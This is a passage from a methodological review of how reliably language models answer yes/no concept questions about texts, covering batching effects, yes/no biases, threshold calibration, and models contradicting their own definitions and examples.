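Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of this. Even the best model's flip rate of 11% would change about two answers in a list of 20. The researchers then trained the models to give an item the same verdict in a list as they give it alone. This raised agreement for Llama-3.1-8B to 83% but did not help Qwen3-32B.

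Asking for several judgments at once can also make them more alike. *Multi-Crit* (2025) had models compare two responses on several criteria. The models were more likely to favour the same response on every criterion when they judged all the criteria at once, although the prompt told them to treat each one independently. Psychologists call this a halo effect when people do it, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) asks about one criterion at a time to avoid it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) suggests that human raters show the effect too. It measured how far scores for different traits of an essay moved together after a statistical adjustment, and they did so less for models than for people. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the models, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the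 human raters.

Asking questions separately does not always improve accuracy. Mikhailov and colleagues found little average difference between judging five criteria together and judging them in separate calls. When the models also had to explain their verdicts, separate calls lowered agreement with people for all twelve models. Having the criteria side by side may have helped the models tell them apart. When Pipal and colleagues increased the number of properties per prompt from one to ten, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points for seven of the eight models. With 25 properties, it fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for those seven and by 15.5 for GPT-5-nano. The padded prompt, which was as long as the one with 25 properties but asked about only four, caused no such loss, so the number of questions must have been the cause.

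### Several texts in one prompt

Researchers can also save money by asking one question about many texts at once. Pipal and colleagues consider batches of 25 to 100 tweets safe for most models, because six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets in a prompt. As with reworded prompts, though, steady accuracy can hide many changed answers. Xie and Alanwar give the exact relation for yes/no decisions. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the error rates in two conditions and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

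$$\text{flip rate}=e_A+e_B-2e_{AB}.$$

Two conditions that each get 20% of the items wrong can disagree on anything from none of the items to 40% of them.

Xie and Alanwar had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 online comments for harm and 2,000 school answers for correctness, in random batches of 25. Sorting the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. Some decisions changed even though the model had given them a high probability. For example, Qwen3-4B marked a pupil's answer as correct with a probability of 0.97 when the answer appeared alone, but as only partly correct in two batches, once with a probability that rounds to 1.00.

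The researchers edited replies halfway through and found that both the earlier verdicts and the other texts in the batch influenced decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions, and replacing the other texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Smaller batches helped only a little, since even with five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of the decisions differed from those made on single items.

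Answers to easy questions were much more stable. When the models judged whether a review deserved at least four stars, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions. Answers to concept questions with few borderline texts should also be more stable.

Xie and Alanwar also explain why a small influence can flip many answers. Suppose a model compares a score for each text with a threshold $h$, measured in standard deviations from the average score, and let $D$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the rest of the batch. If the scores follow a normal distribution and $D$ is small,

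$$\text{flip rate}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\,e^{-h^2/2}.$$

When half the answers are "yes", $h$ is 0, and a $D$ of 1% flips 4.5% of the answers. For a question with a base rate of 12%, like the average question in Sun and colleagues' test, the formula gives a flip rate of about 2.3%. Half of those flips turn a 1 into a 0, so nearly a tenth of the 1s would become 0s, and about as many 0s would become 1s.

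Batching can also change how often a model gives a particular answer. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had models decide which studies belonged in five literature reviews, one study at a time or in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of the decisions by Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of those by GPT-5-mini. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant, Llama included more studies when it saw them in batches. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, its inclusion rate fell by 25 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the model may tend to include a middling share of each batch, though one balanced review is weak evidence for this. Stating the true share in the prompt did not correct the shift.

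For yes/no questions with a clear definition, the other texts in the prompt should not change the answer. This is less clear for graded questions such as "How formal is this text?", because people's ratings also depend on what else they have seen.

Xie and Alanwar compared answers to single items with the majority verdict from 15 different batches. Where the two differed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so answers to single items are not always more accurate. De Santis and colleagues found that accuracy on the bird attributes rose from 69.5% to 74.0% when the model labelled one image per call instead of a grid of 25, though part of the gain may come from showing each image at a larger size. They kept the grid because single images would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet, a much larger collection, from $370 to $9,250.

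For text, separate calls need not cost much more. If many prompts begin with the same words, a server can store its computation for that part and reuse it. Benara and colleagues note that this reduces the computation needed to ask many questions about one text, if the text comes first and the question last. To ask one question about many texts, a researcher can put the question, its definition and the examples first. According to Xie and Alanwar, some commercial providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less for the stored part, but only if it is at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model. Many concept questions are shorter than that, although researchers who run a model on their own computers face no such minimum. Researchers who still prefer lists or batches can shuffle the order and ask a sample of the questions separately, which gives a flip rate for their own material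 without human labels.

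## Biases towards yes and towards no

Rewording a question or reshuffling a batch changes some answers from no to yes and others from yes to no. Many models are also consistently biased towards one answer, whatever the text contains. A yes-bias raises the margin of "yes" over "no" for nearly every text, and a no-bias lowers it. A biased model can therefore give very stable answers that are repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

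### What a bias does to a feature

Let $\pi$ be the true base rate of a concept, $\alpha$ the share of texts without the concept that nevertheless get a "yes", and $\beta$ the share of texts with the concept that get a "no". The base rate in the stored feature is then

$$\pi'=\alpha+\pi\,(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Suppose that 120 of 1,000 sentences mention time. A model with a yes-bias stores a 1 for all 120 but also for 44 of the other 880, so $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 0. The feature's base rate is 16.4%, and more than a quarter of its 1s are wrong. A model with a no-bias never stores a wrong 1 but misses 44 of the 120 sentences (37%), so the feature's base rate is 7.6%. Both models are correct on 95.6% of the sentences, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the yes-bias from the no-bias.

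One-sided errors, unlike flips in both directions, do not cancel when a researcher counts the 1s, and adding more texts doesn't remove the bias. A researcher can still compare two groups of texts if the same model labelled both with the same error rates, but the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two error rates. If a different model labelled each group, the whole difference may come from the models.

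### Four pulls in one answer

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Survey designers often avoid agree/disagree questions because of it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect in people.

A model that answers "yes" too often may be acquiescing, or it may have a simpler bias. When it answers "yes" to "Does the sentence mention time?", it agrees with an assertion, but it also produces a particular word, picks the option that the prompt lists first and gives an affirmative verdict. A bias towards any of these would raise the number of 1s.

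| Pull | A comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with an assertion | "Does the sentence mention time?" against "The sentence mentions time. Do you agree?" |
| Preferring the word "yes" or "no" | The same question with "yes" and "no" against neutral labels such as K and L |
| Preferring the first or last option | "Answer yes or no" against "Answer no or yes" |
| Preferring the affirmative verdict | A question against its reverse, with neutral labels and both orders |

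Acquiescence and a preference for the affirmative verdict are hard to tell apart, since either can make a model affirm both a question and its reverse. But acquiescence needs a claim to agree with, while a preference for the affirmative verdict could appear even when the question favours neither side. Phrases such as "right?" supply such a claim, and they raised the share of "yes" answers in many of the models that Takayama and colleagues tested.

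### Evidence from questions about texts

Braun tested five models on nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, with 37,975 question variations in total. Every text came from a legal document, but some tasks were close to concept questions, such as whether a sentence is a definition. A neutral prompt offered two named options, for example "Valid" or "Void". The other prompts asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, "Don't you agree" that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees.

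In English, models gave more answers equivalent to "no" to the plain yes/no question than to the neutral prompt, with increases of 31% to 203% depending on the model. In German, the change ranged from a 24% decrease to a 220% increase, and in Polish from a 29% decrease to a 536% increase, with no clear pattern across models or prompts.

Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Four of the five models also said "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral prompt. However, answering "no" to the "disagree" question is equivalent to picking the first option. Converting Braun's counts into the share of answers that reject the first option makes the prompts comparable.

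| English prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-24B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, two named options | 14% | 20% | 12% | 48% | 37% |
| "Is this …?" (no) | 41% | 62% | 29% | 63% | 63% |
| "Do you agree …?" (no) | 33% | 58% | 25% | 62% | 58% |
| "Do you disagree …?" (yes) | 59% | 78% | 53% | 92% | 57% |

In the last row, a "yes" rejects the option, so a bias towards the word "no" should lower the share, but the share is higher than under the neutral prompt for every model. A general reluctance to say that the category applies explains the counts at least as well as a preference for a word does. The difference could also come from the neutral prompt, which always listed the same option first and may have inflated that option's share. Whatever the cause, switching from named options to yes/no is likely to change the base rate.

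Older models showed less of a pattern. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 176 pairs of survey questions, with the second question in each pair reworded to invite agreement. They found no consistent human-like tendency to agree, and the models also reacted to spelling mistakes that do not affect people's answers. Braun points out that many of the reworded questions began with phrases like "wouldn't you agree", and that a "yes" to these can be ambiguous.

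The experiment nearest to a concept question is about the tone of news headlines. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to judge 213 headlines while playing survey respondents with given backgrounds. The share of "positive" judgements depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, converted to positive or negative | 39.9% |
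| Neutral labels K and L | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" (yes) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (no) | 59.3% |

The ratings showed no systematic bias compared with the average of eight human annotators, but the two-way answers with neutral labels were too negative. Those labels contain neither "yes" nor "no", so these words cannot be the only cause of the negative bias. The jump to 59.3% looks like a preference for "no", and the researchers' statistical model supports that interpretation. But a headline can also be neither positive nor negative, in which case "no" is a sensible answer to both questions. The prompt told the models that "no" meant positive, but they may have followed the ordinary meaning of the question instead.

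Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the conditions under which the bias grows. They put the same factual questions to four models in a yes/no format and as a choice between two statements. For each format they computed

$$\Delta=\text{accuracy where "no" is right}-\text{accuracy where "yes" is right},$$

which is positive when a model favours the negative answer. They also sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, believed something false or had no relevant knowledge. Where knowledge was missing, $\Delta$ was larger in the yes/no format in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. "No" seems to serve as a default for a model that cannot tell.

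Adding a passage with the relevant facts reduced the bias. This is encouraging for concept questions, because the prompt always contains the text being asked about. But a ten-word fragment that breaks off mid-sentence may not contain enough information to tell whether "the sentence" describes a conflict. A model that defaults to "no" would then record a 0 even though the right answer is "cannot tell".

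### Splitting the bias into its parts

None of these experiments varies the word, the order and the verdict independently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) does so for ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered 1.35 million prompts in total, across 23 configurations that differ mainly in the amount of step-by-step reasoning. The items are twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. No text settles the answer to a dilemma, so the biases are probably larger than for a question such as whether a sentence contains a date.

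Each dilemma has two courses of action. Huang first has the models rate how acceptable each course is, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. The difference between the two average ratings gives the model's stance $\theta$, which runs from −1 to 1 and involves no yes/no answer.

The next step is a pair of questions that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" of a course, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" expresses the endorsement, and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses it. Then

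$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-.$$

Suppose a model says "yes" to the "approve" question 30% of the time and "no" to the "oppose" question 80% of the time. Both answers endorse the course, so $p_+=0.30$ and $p_-=0.80$, which gives $z=0.10$ and $b=-0.50$. The model leans slightly towards the course and has a strong pull towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model rejects the course, and one who asked only the second would conclude that the model endorses it. The stance cancels out of $b$, and a pull towards either answer cancels out of $z$ if it is equally strong in both questions.

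The value of $b$ still mixes the word with its position. Huang therefore computes it once with "yes" printed first, $d_{\text{yf}}$, and once with "no" printed first, $d_{\text{nf}}$:

$$b_{\text{word}}=\tfrac12(d_{\text{yf}}+d_{\text{nf}}),\qquad b_{\text{position}}=\tfrac12(d_{\text{yf}}-d_{\text{nf}}).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d_{\text{yf}}$ was −0.91, close to the strongest possible pull towards "no", −1. This is the sum of −0.70 from the word, a pull towards "no", and −0.21 from the position, a pull towards the option printed last. Both effects therefore favour "no" when "yes" is printed first. When "no" is printed first, the position effect favours "yes" instead, and the total is −0.49.

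In a yes/no question, a bias towards the word "yes" can't be distinguished from a bias towards the affirmative verdict, because the word always gives that verdict. Huang separates the two by telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, then independently varying the verb, the meaning of the labels and their order, which produces eight versions of each question. Each label and each position stands for "yes" equally often, so any remaining preference for the affirmative side must come from the verdict.

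| Model, without reasoning | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models favour a particular word and a particular position in the prompt, but show no measurable preference for rejecting a course of action. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the usual check of asking a question and its reverse, yet it strongly favours the affirmative verdict when the answers are labelled A and B. One explanation is that an opposite bias towards the word "no" hides this preference in ordinary yes/no questions. If so, replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels to avoid bias would remove the bias that had kept the answers balanced. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini show weaker versions of the same pattern.

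The figure of +0.42 depends on how Huang reversed the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the pull in GPT-5.6-Luna shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. The larger figure therefore reflects how this model handles the words "approve" and "oppose", and the same pull may not appear in questions about whether a text mentions time.

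Huang also models how the bias depends on the item:

$$p_\pm=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta\pm m_f}{s}\right).$$

Here $m_f$ is the shift that the format causes (Huang writes $m$), and $s$ is small for a model whose answers switch abruptly from no to yes as its stance changes. With $m_f=0.2$ and $s=0.3$, a dilemma with $\theta=0$ gives probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34, a gap of 0.32. At $\theta=0.9$, the same shift gives 0.98 and 0.91, a gap of 0.06. A test on clear cases can therefore miss a bias. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both had a small average bias in some configurations. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls, so its small bias reflects real robustness. Only three were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and in the fitted model its small average bias results from large word and position effects that offset each other.

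### Which way models lean

People show little of this bias in comparable tests. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One set of dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers asked both about taking an action and about not taking it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

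*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers trace the bias to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, while the original pretrained version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. For factual questions, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found the opposite effect. It tested six models before and after such training, and the trained versions usually spread their answers more evenly. Chat training may make models cautious about approving conduct without making them more likely to answer no to factual questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun.

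In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another, for example whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". They measured this by subtracting accuracy on questions where "no" was correct from accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1. Scores ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Size and maker did not predict the direction. Within the Qwen3 family, for example, the 4B model scored −0.57, the 8B model +0.28 and the 14B model −0.39.

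Half of these questions contained a negation, and for some of the stronger models those questions account for the apparent bias. Claude Opus 4.7 has an overall score of −0.25, but on the questions without negation it was right 89% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no". Qwen3-0.6B got 99.7% and 3% on the same questions because it said "yes" to almost everything. Researchers have to measure the bias for each model, prompt and question they use, since no standard correction applies to all language models.

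### Reversing the question and balancing the options

Asking both "Does the sentence mention time?" and its reverse should cancel a constant bias towards "yes" or "no". Huang's formulas can be illustrated with the headlines that Lu and colleagues used. Counting "yes" to "Is this headline positive?" as positive gives $p_+=0.232$, and counting "no" to "Is this headline negative?" as positive gives $p_-=0.593$. Their average is 41%, close to the 40% from the graded ratings. Averaging corrects the base rate but not the individual values. At least 36% of the paired answers must have been "no" to both questions to produce these percentages. Each of those pairs averages to 0.5, so the researcher still has to decide what to store.

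The reversed question also has to be a true complement of the original. "Does the sentence contain no reference to time?" qualifies, but replacing "positive" with "negative" does not produce a complement. Negation can also cause errors. Hasan and colleagues found that models correctly answered 58% of questions beginning "Is it false that", but only 29% of those beginning "Does it not follow that". In matched pairs, average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% with "not correct" or "not valid", and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 61 points. Part of this may be due to ambiguity in English, because "Is it not correct that …?" can be read as a request for agreement. A reversed concept question should therefore not open with "Does it not" or "Is it not", and a small test on labelled texts can show whether the model handles the reverse as well as the original.

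Balancing the order of the options carries no such risk. To correct individual values, the researcher must ask about each text in both orders and combine the two answers. Choosing one order at random for each text protects the base rate but turns a steady bias into noise in the feature. Balancing the order would not remove the word term of −0.70 in Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Song and colleagues found that printing the options as "(A) Yes (B) No" usually reduced the lean towards "no" and improved accuracy in three of their four models. Offering "I don't know" also reduced the lean, but on yes/no questions within each model's knowledge, it turned about 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct "no" answers into "I don't know", compared with 7% of GPT-4o's. The feature would also need a third value for "I don't know".

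Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased the bias in Song and colleagues' tests. But in Huang's tests, more reasoning moved the apparent bias towards zero, by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. Huang's models are newer, and some had a large reasoning budget, which may explain the difference. At low reasoning settings, some models skipped the requested reasoning on nearly every call.

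Averaging over wordings, which can reduce flips in both directions, leaves a pull that all the wordings share.

### Calibrating the threshold

If a model's margins are all too low by a similar amount, a researcher can lower the cut-off instead of changing the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova take about 100 questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no", and compute the average log-probability of each option. They then subtract these averages from the model's log-probabilities for every new question. With two options, this is the same as storing a 1 whenever the margin $m$ exceeds

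$$\bar m=\tfrac12(\bar m_{\text{yes}}+\bar m_{\text{no}}),$$

where $\bar m_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar m_{\text{no}}$ are the average margins for questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no".

Suppose the average margin is +1 for sentences that mention time and −3 for the rest. The new threshold is −1, so a sentence with a margin of −0.4 changes from 0 to 1.

The table gives the effect on an 8B Llama 3.1 model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The researchers measure bias as how far the share of "yes" answers is from one half, the correct share, so the largest possible value is 0.5. The reading questions give the model a short text, such as a sentence saying that Julie went to the park, and ask where she is. The property questions ask, for example, whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun.

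| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a short text | Base | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| Reading a short text | Instruction-trained | 86.6% | 88.7% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Properties of things | Base | 79.0% | 87.0% | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| Properties of things | Instruction-trained | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.036 | 0.011 |

The base model gave the same answer to 91% of the reading questions, and changing the threshold between yes and no removed most of its errors. The model had the information to answer the questions, but its original threshold was in the wrong place. Changing the threshold helped the instruction-trained model much less.

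The calibration set needs equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. If a researcher averaged the margins of a random sample with a base rate of 12%, the example above would give a threshold of $0.12\times1+0.88\times(-3)=-2.52$, and many sentences that don't mention time would get a 1. An older method, batch calibration, averages unlabelled examples in this way. It did nearly as well in Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison, but their questions were evenly balanced, unlike most concept questions. Finding 50 positive examples at a base rate of 12% would take about 420 randomly chosen texts.

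The correction also has to be redone for each set-up. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the gains in both accuracy and balance. Only 10% of transfers to another model, 10% to another prompt and 22% to another dataset succeeded. If each concept question needs its own 100 labels, a bottleneck model with five concepts requires a manageable 500 labels, but the 674 questions of Benara and colleagues would require 67,400.

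For long lists of questions, an easier method is to replace the content with "N/A" and measure how far the model leans towards yes or no. This needs no labels. On the base model, it raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points on the reading questions and 6.9 on the property questions, compared with 28.9 and 8.0 for the labelled calibration. All of these methods need the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

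### Transcribing answers from free text

Huang's last method uses no answer options. The model writes what it would do in its own words, and a second model records which course of action it chose, or that it made no clear choice. Two models from different companies did this recording, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They disagreed only about whether a reply was clear enough to count, and never recorded opposite choices for the same reply. The correlation between the recorded choices and the graded ratings, calculated for each dilemma, had a median of 0.87.

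The agreement between the second models shows only that they can read the replies reliably; the replies themselves may still be wrong. For a concept question such as whether a text mentions time, the answering model would write a sentence, and the second model would turn it into a yes, a no or a blank. This at least doubles the number of calls and makes each reply longer, which rules it out for the 104 million answers behind a large embedding. It is practical on a few hundred texts per question, and it needs no human labels. If the share of "yes" on those texts clearly differs from the share in the ordinary yes/no answers, the format is biasing the feature.

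## Contradictions among a model's answers about one concept

In the experiments described so far, researchers kept the task the same and changed the wording, the surrounding prompt or the answer format. Models can also contradict themselves across different tasks that involve the same concept. A model may correctly define slant rhyme (a rhyme between similar but not identical sounds), yet answer "no" when asked whether an example is one, even if it has just written that example itself. This matters for question sets because asking a model what irony is, though quick, may not show whether it can correctly answer "Does the text contain irony?"

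Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how consistent a model's answers about a concept are, in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*. For multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they collected related facts from ConceptNet, a database of links between common concepts. They turned each fact into a yes/no question, such as whether books are used for school, and paired it with a false counterpart because some small models were strongly biased toward answering yes. They defined conceptual consistency as how well a model's score on these background questions predicts whether it gets the main question right. Consistency was low to moderate and generally rose with model size, in models of up to 66 billion parameters.

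Part of that rise may reflect higher accuracy on the main questions. The researchers measured prediction by average precision, where even a useless predictor scores about as high as the share of main questions the model answers correctly. Missing a background fact is also not a contradiction, since someone can know what a mountain is without knowing that mountains can have tundra.

### Defining a concept and applying it

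Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for direct contradictions. They chose 32 concepts from three fields: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each concept had to consist of general rules for telling instances from non-instances, which excluded single facts such as a date of birth.

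Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three further tasks:

- Classify: decide whether an example is a true instance. For literature and game theory, each concept had five true and five false examples. For the biases, the models read 40 Reddit posts, and the correct label was the majority view of three experts.
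- Generate: write an instance that meets extra conditions, for example one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Edit: change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The published classification scores are twice the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The scores for generating and editing are plain error rates, so the table halves the classification scores to match. The table's last column comes from a separate test in which models judged their own examples.

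| Model | Classify: wrong | Generate: wrong | Edit: wrong | Own examples: verdict contradicts intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

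The classification task is the most relevant here because its prompt is a concept question. Error rates across models ranged from 9% to 27% in game theory, 20% to 33% for literary techniques, and 31% to 41% for the biases. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter entry test, requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

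These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found a comparable gap in calculation tasks, where models solved a standard problem but failed a version in which the usual method didn't apply. The failure rate fell from 36% to 3% across nine model configurations as the models got stronger.

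### Models judging their own examples

A model with a mistaken but stable idea of slant rhyme would give answers that differ from experts' but are consistent with each other. To measure inconsistency separately from error, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether each one was an instance. In 11% of cases, the model's answer didn't match the category it had written the example for.

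If every example either is or is not an instance, a contradiction means that exactly one of the two steps, writing or judging, went wrong. As with flip rates, cases where both steps go wrong are not detected, for example when a model writes a faulty slant rhyme and then accepts it. The 11% is therefore a minimum for the sum of the two error rates, and it does not show how the errors divide between writing and judging. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, made mostly consistent errors. It contradicted itself in only 2% of cases, but it misclassified 24% of the examples in the main study and failed 52% of the edits.

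In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models identified the concepts themselves from benchmark questions, 491 in all. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 on valid examples they had written and 0.67 on deliberately invalid ones. If guessing agrees half the time, these scores correspond to contradiction rates of about 5.5% and 16.5%.

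The true rates may be higher, because "yes" was the consistent answer in both tests. The questions were whether a text was a valid example and whether it was an invalid example, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 1 on both, but no better than chance in the 2025 version. However, some contradictions are random variation. When the researchers repeated 200 test cases five times each, an average of 7.7% of the runs differed from the most common result for that case.

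Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more self-consistent models reproduced more of the medical mistakes on a physician-validated list, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. This pattern comes from comparing only ten models. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Choosing the most self-consistent model therefore does not remove the need to check its answers.

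### From contradiction to missing concept

Many readers take such results to show that the models lack the concepts. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The model defines the concept correctly.
2. Anyone who has a concept recognises its instances and does not reject an example that they have just given.
3. The model misclassifies instances or rejects its own examples.
4. Therefore the model lacks the concept, and its definition has some other source, such as remembered text.

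The correct definition is not needed to reach the conclusion that the model lacks the concept. It serves to show that a definition can mislead, which is the point that Mancoridis and colleagues develop formally. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one and $\mathcal F_h$ as the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

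$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

For example, a person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write every haiku accordingly, so asking for the definition exposes the mistake. A model's interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal F_h$, so it can pass the same test and still misapply the concept. A test that shows understanding in people may therefore not show it in a model. The stronger conclusion that the model has no concept at all depends on the claim in step 2, and people may not meet that standard either.

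*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the Potemkin study never measured how often people fail its tasks. (The post also corrects the study's scores, but it goes too far by also halving the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled.) Mancoridis and colleagues' only response to the concern about difficulty is a selection of errors that they think people who understand the concept would not make. People do sometimes contradict themselves, so the argument holds only if models do so much more often, and showing that requires a human comparison.

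Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested an older model, GPT-3, in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They took the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians and used three methods to estimate how similar the 30 things were. The first used lists of features, the second used choices about which of two words is closer to a third, and the third used direct ratings on a seven-point scale. They then calculated how much of the variation in one method's estimates could be explained by another's.

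| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and three-word choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Three-word choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

GPT-3 was clearly less coherent than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The human figures pool many people's answers, which removes individual lapses, while the GPT-3 figures come from a single model. Most of the structures also separated tools from animals strongly but showed much less detail within each group, so the percentages may not reflect finer distinctions well.

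GPT-3 answered yes/no questions such as "Are alligators ectothermic?" for 580 features of each of the 30 things, which gave each thing a small question-answer embedding. Distances between these embeddings explained 89% of the variation in distances based on people's feature lists, and also 89% of the variation in distances based on people's ratings. GPT-3's own ratings explained only 51% of the variation in distances based on people's ratings. The contradiction between GPT-3's tasks therefore came largely from its ratings, and discarding the yes/no answers because of it would have been a mistake.

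Differences in difficulty also explain some contradictions. Defining a mixed-strategy equilibrium takes one sentence, but the generation task required a game in which the equilibrium has a specified probability, which takes algebra to find. Gemini 2.0 failed all nine generation tasks in game theory but correctly classified 82% of the examples in that field. One condition, as printed, is impossible to meet because it requires every payoff in a symmetric game to be different, while such a game gives both players the same payoff whenever they choose the same strategy. This affects at most seven of the 224 generated examples. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap for Chinese neologisms, where models could explain a new expression but not restore the form it derives from, and suggests that the second task is rare in training data.

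Difficulty explains the classification errors less well, since deciding whether a short example is a slant rhyme doesn't require writing one. The Reddit posts are a partial exception because it is debatable whether a worried post shows "naive cynicism", and some of the errors there may be reasonable disagreements with the experts.

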